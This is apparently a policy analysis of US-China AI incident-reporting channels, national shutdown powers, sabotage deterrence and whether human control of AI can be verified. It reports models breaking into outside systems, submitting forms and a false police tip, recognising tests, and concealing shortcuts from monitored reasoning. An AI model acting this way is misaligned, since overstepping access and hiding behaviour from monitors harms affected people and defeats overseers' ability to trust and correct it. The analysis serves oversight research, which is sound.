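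The last attempt at a U.S.-China dialogue on AI failed partly because of its staffing. At the first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science and industry ministries played only a supporting role. The channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how it was staffed. In 2026 the leads are a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, who have the authority to make an agreement hold but could do little to help an engineer who urgently needed to identify a runaway agent.

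*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* provisionally recommends housing the channel in civilian agencies, because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military ones. Both governments would formally recognize the channel, which would have provisions for renewal and could later take on more tasks or countries. Attacks that one state can clearly attribute to the other would be handled elsewhere, and might fall under a planned agreement on crisis communication between the two militaries, which China announced alongside the AI channel. This division works well when a state reports its own accident, since it knows that it did not intend one. It works less well when a state discovers an intruder and wants to ask the other state about it, because it can't yet tell whether this is an accident or an attack, and so doesn't know which channel to use.

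The definition of an incident matters just as much. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that affect national security. A break-in at a power grid would presumably qualify, while the Australian case might not. Suppose staff in State X's data centre can't stop a system for an hour, but the system never leaves the building. Y would learn more about human control from that incident than from most break-ins, but X could reasonably decide that it didn't threaten any country's national security and not report it.

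LaRoche argues that the two countries share no understanding of how to respond to an alert. Y might thank X and block the agent, but it might also cut network links or demand to see the logs. The published texts do not oblige X to answer Y's questions.

Some experts would settle these matters through practice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this. Samm Sacks of New America, quoted by ThePrint, thinks a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important starting point. Brookings has run discussions with the Tsinghua centre since 2019. Its article on urgent AI risks recommends sharing information regularly instead of bargaining, and leaving red lines until the two sides have gradually built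 confidence. *Advancing human control of military AI*, a separate Brookings publication by an American and a Chinese author, discusses what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security, a subject on which their leaders have since found some common ground. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology just after the September summit, likewise recommends that Washington and Beijing acquire "a habit of talking" before they need one.

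A habit of talking requires both sides to be willing. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS said that China had not publicly set out clear objectives for the renewed dialogue, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed agenda items. She still thought the Hugging Face break-in had made regular communication more vital.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a different order to the UN Security Council in September. He said countries should begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The Brookings approach is easier to start because it doesn't require solving verification first, but under Amodei's, a government that received an alert would already have some means of checking it.

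### What a warning proves

A warning contains what the sender knows and chooses to pass on. Of the three claims that X might make to Y, a warning helps least in verifying the inventory claim. X can report an accident at a declared site while running an undeclared one, and it is unlikely to report an accident at a site it is hiding. For the procedure claim, a warning may reveal that an agreed safeguard failed, but Y must still rely on X's account of how the safeguard was set up.

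Warnings are better evidence that a state has lost control of its AI than their absence is that it has kept control. If state X admits that an agent escaped human control, state Y has good reason to believe it, because states seldom invent such embarrassing failures. But X's silence could mean that nothing happened, that X hid what happened, or that X never noticed. Anthropic's late discovery of its own model's break-ins shows that the last is a real possibility, and a government that relies on a company's reports wouldn't know about incidents the company had missed.

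How much Y can learn when X reports no incidents depends on how reliably X notices and reports them. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 30% if people in X control their systems and 80% if they don't.

- If X reports nine incidents in ten, Y should expect a silent year with a probability of 73% if people are in control and 28% if they are not. Silence is then fair evidence of control.
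- If X reports only two in ten, the figures are 94% and 84%, and silence means very little.
- If X reports nine in ten while it is in control but only three in ten after losing it, the figures are 73% and 76%. Silence is now useless, and very slightly bad news.

The last case is the most worrying, and it is quite plausible. Staff who have stopped checking what a system does will miss more incidents, and a system that undermines its operators may hide some of them. A government that has lost control of its most valuable technology also has a stronger motive to keep quiet about it.

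### Building a record

Defenders of the channel can reply that Y need not take X's reporting on trust forever. Incidents that spread beyond X's borders leave traces, and victims often find them without help, as Hugging Face did. Y could compare the warnings it receives with the incidents it discovers. If X repeatedly reports incidents that Y would have found anyway, and sometimes ones Y would have missed, Y has reason to think X more candid. An alert could also include technical details, such as network addresses and times, that Y can check against its own logs.

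The lack of penalties may help. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins themselves and now face the prospect of a European investigation. A government that expected each warning to bring sanctions would have a reason to send fewer. A warning channel without command powers might therefore receive more incident reports than an inspectorate that could order a halt.

But such a record would take a long time to build. Suppose that over several years Y discovers ten serious incidents by its own means, and X had already warned it about eight. Y would estimate that X reports 80% of such incidents, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. By the time Y had narrowed the range, the systems in X's data centre would have changed many times, and perhaps the people reporting on them as well.

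The sample is also biased. Y can check only the incidents it can detect, and X has the most reason to report those because Y might catch it concealing them. Ten honest reports about escaped agents show that X is candid about escapes, but much less about whether it would report that its staff had been unable for an hour to stop a system that stayed inside the data centre. To check that, Y would need information from inside the data centre, such as the tamper-evident records in Daley's scheme. A state that refuses inspectors to protect its secrets would have similar reasons to refuse to share those records.

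## The case for keeping command in national hands

A government does not need a treaty to read the records in a data centre on its own territory. It can demand them by law, send police with a warrant, and cut the power if the operator refuses. A joint body would have these powers only as long as that government allowed it to.

In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) argue that the US government should have the legal authority and technical means to halt dangerous computing. Wasinger worked at the State Department in the first Trump administration, and Yang is a former political prisoner of China. Their plan relies on courts, a legislature and enforceable duties on companies, all of which a joint body would lack.

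States can also draw on their own intelligence agencies. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, among the American agencies working on AI security. A joint body would know only what its inspectors found and what its members told it, and members would withhold a good deal. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The US government would be very unlikely to share the results with an inspectorate that employed Chinese staff.

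### Votes and vetoes

Wasinger and Yang warn that a real threat may unfold "in hours, not weeks", and they want the law to settle in advance who can order a shutdown. A joint command would need several governments to agree within those same few hours.

Suppose a joint body has six members, and in a real emergency each has a 90% chance of voting for a halt in time. If every member has a veto, the halt goes through only 53% of the time, compared with 90% for a government acting alone. If four votes are enough, it goes through 98% of the time. Majority voting also makes mistaken halts less likely. If each member has a 10% chance of voting to halt a harmless system, a government acting alone would halt one harmless system in ten, while a four-vote majority would halt about one in 800.

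These figures generously assume that the members judge independently. They would probably read the same reports, and X would be voting on its own data centre. Even so, the calculation is a much stronger argument against vetoes than against shared decisions. But the states with the most AI to halt are the most likely to insist on a veto, and the MIRI draft treaty gives them one.

### Who would control the switch

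Whoever captured a body that could halt all advanced AI could stop everyone else's systems and leave their own running. The economist Bryan Caplan described the more general danger of a world government turning totalitarian in his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that the example of freer neighbours helped to undermine twentieth-century totalitarian states, and that a totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours.

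Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, found the same distrust in the online polls he ran for *My techno-optimism* (2023). He asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade or let one company, government or multinational body monopolise it. Delay won all nine polls. Buterin's followers are not a representative sample, and the question applies better to a single shared laboratory like MAGIC than to an inspectorate that could only stop work.

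Wasinger and Yang accept that a government could "certainly" abuse a national switch, but they answer that law and democratic accountability can restrain this power as they restrain others. That answer is reasonable for Americans, who can sue or vote, but weaker for people elsewhere, and weaker still for people in a country without independent courts. If two countries have most of the world's advanced chips, two national switches also concentrate power a great deal, although each government would at least have a rival it could not switch off.

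### Why a leader would refuse

Limits on capability or compute affect the most advanced country first. A joint command would therefore issue most of its early orders to that country, and some of the states voting for those orders would be hoping to catch up. The leading country would be accepting limits now in return for limits on its rivals later, and it might expect to stay ahead without the bargain.

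The United States sees itself in this position. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says the administration's basic calculation is that AI is a race that "can and should be won". Trump's adviser Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, Trump promised in a post to "cherish" the industry and watch over it as it grew, while also "looking for BAD" (quoted in Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*).

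Critics dispute that countries are in an AI race. An essay in Fortune (2026) contrasts AI with the game of chicken, in which one driver gains when the other swerves. One country's use of a model does not use it up, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites evidence that the American account misreads China's priorities. These criticisms weaken the case for racing over ordinary AI products, but they are less reassuring to a government that fears the first self-improving system will decide everything. A state that believes it is in a race may stay out of a treaty even if that belief is mistaken.

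### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has started to build national oversight of AI, though so far without a way to halt the technology in an emergency. On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and one of its purposes is to ensure that America, in Trump's words, "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) adds that the task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

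Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to produce a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and they assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a reporting system.

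The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which goes further than the US-China incident channel on one important point. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on their task or the measures meant to ensure human oversight. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A system that spent an hour blocking its operators' attempts to stop it would probably meet this definition, even if it never got out of State X's data centre. The guidance also covers near misses and advises developers to check and strengthen containment before restarting an agent.

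The guidance is voluntary, and companies still notice some incidents late. Hoefer writes that one of Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, after a practice form failed to load. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. National authorities would have had the power to act in July, but nobody had told them of a problem.

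The companies' own commitments are firmer than they were in September, when six of them signed a plan that Duball describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the White House published dates for the plan. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

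### An emergency brake and a firewall

Wasinger and Yang want the Force to then design a defence against AI incidents that could cause human extinction. The defence would begin with an early-warning system combining mandatory incident reports, independent monitoring and intelligence from the operators of networks and infrastructure. They want the government to employ its own experts instead of relying on companies' assurances. They would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and pay them according to the severity of the risk they exposed.

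The second part is a domestic shutdown. Data centres have backup generators, so cutting them off from the grid would not be enough. Operators would have a legal duty to shut down their own equipment on a lawful order, and would need the means to do it. Advanced chips would have features that could verify their location and disable them. A shutdown would go through the following steps:

1. Independent experts verify an imminent existential threat that leaves no safer alternative. The evidence has to meet an extraordinary standard.
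2. An independent authority gives rapid approval, under triggers and powers that Congress has already written into law.
3. Operators stop the dangerous computing. The order covers as little else as possible and protects essential services.
4. Courts and Congress review the order, which expires automatically.

Wasinger and Yang would have the government test this machinery before any crisis. They do not say who the independent experts would be or what would count as proof. The strict standard protects companies from a president who wants to punish them, but it could delay the order until an AI had copied itself elsewhere. If staff could not stop an AI for an hour, that would be alarming but would probably fall well short of a verified existential threat. Even a purely national power to stop an AI therefore depends on someone being able to tell quickly whether people are still in control.

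The third part is an international firewall. If the threat came from State X, the United States would isolate X's system from American networks and computing infrastructure. It could block traffic from X's data centre and close the system's accounts on American cloud services. An agent might still get through from a third country or from computers it had already broken into. Wasinger and Yang therefore propose that the United States coordinate emergency procedures with allies, starting with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and set up a crisis channel with Beijing. Congress would have to prevent governments from using the firewall for censorship.

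### Deterrence by sabotage

A firewall leaves the system in X running. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe how a rival might stop it without X's consent. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If X made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, and X would hold back because it expected this.

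A rival's possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage. They want states to make this sequence of escalation clear to one another, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people. They regard AI research carried out entirely by AI as especially dangerous, since it could give its owner a decisive lead or escape the owner's control.

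MAIM avoids votes and vetoes, but it still requires a state to see what its rival is doing. Suppose State Y has a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, and its sabotage then works 70% of the time. Y would stop 42% of such projects, and even perfect sabotage would raise this only to 60%. False alarms are just as serious, because Y might attack another nuclear power's infrastructure over a harmless project. If one large project in twenty is dangerous, and Y's spies raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, about two alarms in three will be false.

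Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that chips and data centres are poor indicators of how close a project is to superintelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, with no equally clear point at which to strike. Sabotage may also only delay X, since X keeps its engineers and any copies of the weights it has stored elsewhere.

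Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work with imperfect information and somewhat vague red lines, as it did in the nuclear case, and that foreign intelligence services have many ways into AI companies. The reply is plausible for a big project with thousands of employees and weak security, but less so as security improves. In June 2026 Trump directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). If they succeed, China will find it harder to steal American models and to find out whether an American project has become dangerous enough to sabotage.

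Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency and inspections to reduce the risk of misreading a rival. Their strategy would not include a joint command, but it would work better with something like an inspectorate.

### When the other government does not act

Wasinger and Yang concede that "no national firewall will suffice alone". Supporters of joint command also object that X's government may be able to stop its AI system but decide not to. X would bear nearly all the losses from stopping, while much of the damage from not stopping might fall on other countries. If X would suffer a fifth of the damage, it has reason to wait until the risk is five times the level at which the world as a whole would want it to stop. A race makes this worse, because X would also lose its lead by stopping.

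Rivals have good reason to doubt national assurances, too. If OpenAI chose and paid an auditor under a voluntary pledge to the White House, officials in Beijing could rely on a clean report only if they trusted the company, the auditor and the American government. That would be true even if the auditor found real faults and got them fixed. American officials would have the same trouble with a certificate from a Chinese ministry. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a Washington Examiner opinion article written before Xi's September visit, called on Trump to secure a strong international agreement instead, to end a competition that raises the chance of people losing control of AI.

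National control of the shutdown system is compatible with foreign inspection. The arguments about police powers, vetoes and capture are mostly arguments against letting outsiders give orders. X could keep sole authority to shut down its data centre and still let Y's inspectors examine the shutdown system and watch a test. X's remaining reason to refuse would be fear that the inspectors might learn too much.

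## Whether anyone can measure human control of an AI system

Suppose State X set secrecy aside and gave State Y's inspectors everything its own engineers have, including the model weights, logs and test results. Sceptics argue that the inspectors still could not verify that people can correct and stop the system, because X's engineers cannot establish this themselves. A joint body relies on the developer's evidence and usually sees only part of it, so it cannot confirm human control if the full evidence does not show it.

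This is a strong argument, but it assumes that outsiders never learn more than the developer, which is not quite true. They can run tests that the developer did not think of or did not want to run, and they can compare companies. METR, an American group that evaluates frontier models, did some of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. None of the four can see that much of the other three. But METR uses much the same methods as the companies. An outside body can catch a careless or self-serving developer, but it is limited by the same science.

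### Tests of behaviour

Evaluators most often gather evidence by putting a model in a situation where it could do something it shouldn't, repeating the test many times and counting the failures. A failure is solid evidence because the model really did it, but good behaviour is weaker evidence. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such situations is below about 0.1%. Even then, a system that carries out a million tasks a day could fail up to a thousand times daily.

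Even that bound assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 of the 3,000 tests provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises to about 1%. If it recognises 99 in 100, the bound is nearly 10%, and if it recognises them all, the tests provide no such evidence. Evaluators seldom know how many tests a model has recognised, so they don't know which of these bounds applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

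An experiment from September 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a test result when a model may treat its environment as simulated. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%. The newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might therefore do no harm on a real network, and the 30% figure would then overstate the danger. But during the original break-in, Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, although it was on the real internet.

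To find out whether Mythos 5 believed this, Anthropic's researchers restarted it from various points in the original incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the network was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with its task. An inspector may therefore be unable to get a clear answer about whether a model knew it was being tested.

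None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

Outside testers can find some of those gaps, but their tests carry some risk. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was the institute's normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate in that set-up could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. An inspectorate that ran its own tests would need containment at least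 as good as the developer's to avoid the risk of causing similar incidents.

### Records of real use

Logs of what a system did at work avoid the problem of artificial tests. Companies have started to publish more of what they find there. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour that the company had observed in the previous six months. (Misalignment is a tendency to act against the intentions of the people responsible for a model.)

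Finding the behaviour in the logs is difficult. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found its first three break-ins, but it missed a group of runs that also had internet access. The company came across them in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each flagged record would need about 77 working years. A joint body would therefore have to use AI to read the logs and decide whether to trust the developer's AI or bring its own.

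Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

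The false tip to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam, so it did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three went unnoticed for about three months.

These delays are probably shorter than is typical, because they cover only incidents that someone found. The break-ins were also relatively easy to detect, since Claude never tried to hide what it had done. However, Anthropic has since introduced monitors that can block actions as they happen, and in the company's tests the monitors reliably caught these behaviours. Detection may now take minutes instead of months, at least for the kinds of incident Anthropic already knows about.

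### Written reasoning and model internals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check this text for signs of trouble. The text would be an obvious thing to show an inspector, but it is useful evidence only if it records what actually drives the model's behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector reading the reasoning would have seen a great improvement, when part of the change was that the model had stopped mentioning shortcuts it still took. Google gives this as an example of why it does not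 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Agreements between states could lead developers to create the same problem deliberately. If a joint body judged developers by how reassuring their models' reasoning looked, developers would have a motive to train the reasoning to look reassuring. The body could ban such training and have inspectors check the training code for compliance. These inspections would check only procedure, but they would help preserve one of the few sources of evidence about control.

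A model's reasoning can mislead even when nobody has trained it to look good. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because its argument that its surroundings were simulated would have convinced them too. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake. In July they described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, mainly because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then Anthropic had given Congress a similar explanation in a letter that it later walked back, according to a list of criticisms summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the United States had passed the July account to China through an incident channel, China would have received an explanation that was honest but wrong.

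Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it works, looking for patterns that correspond to ideas, such as the idea that a website is real. In principle, this lets them check a model's statements against its internal state instead of relying on further statements. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's analysis "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state supported. Such evidence is useful as corroboration but too weak to support a certificate. If researchers find no sign of deception, they may have looked for the wrong pattern.

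### METR's review of a safety case

A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that a given system is safe in a given use. A formal proof would be stronger, but nobody has one for a frontier model. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is close to a safety case. Its argument that the risk of catastrophe is low rests on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

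This format lets a reviewer see exactly which claims have to be true. If the conclusion needed all eight claims, and each independently had a 95% chance of being right, the argument would have only a 66% chance of holding. The actual argument is stronger because some claims are there in case others fail. But in the report, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

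On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text, but made no redactions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic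 had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review supports the sceptics on the main point. A developer with full access wrote down its best argument, and expert reviewers accepted the conclusion for a reason that has little to do with human control. If an AI system is too weak to escape control, its failure to escape doesn't show whether the controls work. But the review also supports the case for outside inspection, since the withheld examples changed the reviewers' opinion. A government that relied on the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring.

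Outsiders have corrected Anthropic on simpler matters too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR objected that a staff survey used as evidence had too small a sample, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had since appeared, and said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

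### How firm the limits on capability are

If people are safe mainly because AI is not yet capable enough, a joint body would need to measure capability well. Measuring capability is easier than measuring a model's intentions, but it is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research.

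For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. By November, METR had much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

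Greater access did not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Like a reader of the redacted version, State Y would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind them.

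### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments already do some measurement together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member.

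The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, members tested the same model on two software platforms to see how differences in method affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the second, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

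The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its account, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, every member except the United States took part. One half of the exercise used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. In their best languages, one agent behaved safely about 57% of the time and the other about 35%. The best rates were around 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation, though the two exercises used different models and topics.

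More important for a joint body, the two AI models that judged the agents' behaviour disagreed with the people who checked their judgements about 23% and 28% of the time. For most languages, the AI judges were too lenient. Today's models are probably better judges than those of 2025, but an inspectorate would need to repeat this check for every model it used.

In the other half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two open models, starting from identical settings and then varying them. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's. Faults in the test machines turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do. The institutes had already learned from the earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". If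 X and Y each tested the same system and got different results, a software setting might explain the difference.

The institutes have since worked on common methods. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reports that members reached a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In July 2026 the network published NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on running and debugging evaluations. The United States hosted the San Diego meeting even though it rejects global governance of AI, so it seems to accept shared measurement more readily than shared authority. But these exercises measured whether agents behave safely and how well they can hack. They did not test whether people could stop an agent working against them, and no member had to expose a secret model to a rival.

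### How much confidence is enough

Supporters of a joint body reply that verification doesn't have to give Y certainty, only enough confidence to be better off with the agreement than without it. This is a good answer to demands for proof, and METR's reviewers did reach a useful judgement from incomplete evidence. The sceptics' argument then depends on how much confidence the available methods can give.

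Suppose Y is 90% confident that people in X control their system. X's system then passes a test that it would pass 95% of the time if people were in control and 50% of the time if they were not. Y should now be about 94% confident. If the system passes three independent tests of this kind, Y's confidence should rise to about 98%. But if a system outside human control would pass all three for the same reason, such as recognising that it was being tested, the second and third tests add almost nothing. A joint body would therefore learn more from different kinds of evidence than from more of the same kind. A single problem can still weaken several kinds of evidence, as in the Mythos 5 case, where the claim that everything was simulated made both the behavioural tests and the written reasoning harder to interpret.

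Some parts of human control can be measured much better than others. X's staff could plant faults in the data centre's records and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 57 out of 60, the true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 86% and 99%. X could also hold unannounced shutdown drills and time them. Stix and colleagues suggest concentrating on where people use the system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, since researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. Inspectors could check whether X's system can connect to the internet or change its own training code without approval. They should test the connection themselves, because Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access when it did.

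With today's methods, a careful joint body could say with fair confidence that X's staff had stopped a particular version of the system in drills, that the monitors caught most planted faults, and that the system was probably not capable enough to defeat people trying to stop it. It could say much less about whether the system would resist if it became capable enough. Y's confidence would therefore rest mainly on the system being too weak to defeat those people, while X is using the AI in its data centre to build a stronger system.

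## Whether a check stays valid when a system improves itself

An inspector approves a specific set of model weights, running with certain software and a certain amount of computing power. If any of these changes, the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply. For example, Y's inspectors might have trusted X's control mainly because the system was too weak to defeat the people in charge. That reason no longer holds for a more capable successor. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, as Google's misplaced penalty did.

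Small risks from each change also add up. Suppose each change to X's system has a 2% chance of undermining people's control in a way that the original inspection could not have caught. If X makes one change a month, the approval has a 78% chance of still being right after a year. If X makes one a week, the chance falls to 35%. In practice, most changes are harmless and a few matter a lot, so inspectors would need to notice those few. Their ability to do so would depend on how X improved the system.

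### Four routes to a better system

Training a new model from scratch is the easiest route to detect, because it uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a data center is easier to spot than the training run inside it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Further training of an existing model takes much less compute. Reinforcement learning, one common method, mostly involves running the model on practice tasks and rewarding good answers, so from outside it looks much like ordinary use. Inspectors who had recorded a digital fingerprint of the approved weights could tell that X had changed them, if they could trust the chips to report which weights were loaded.

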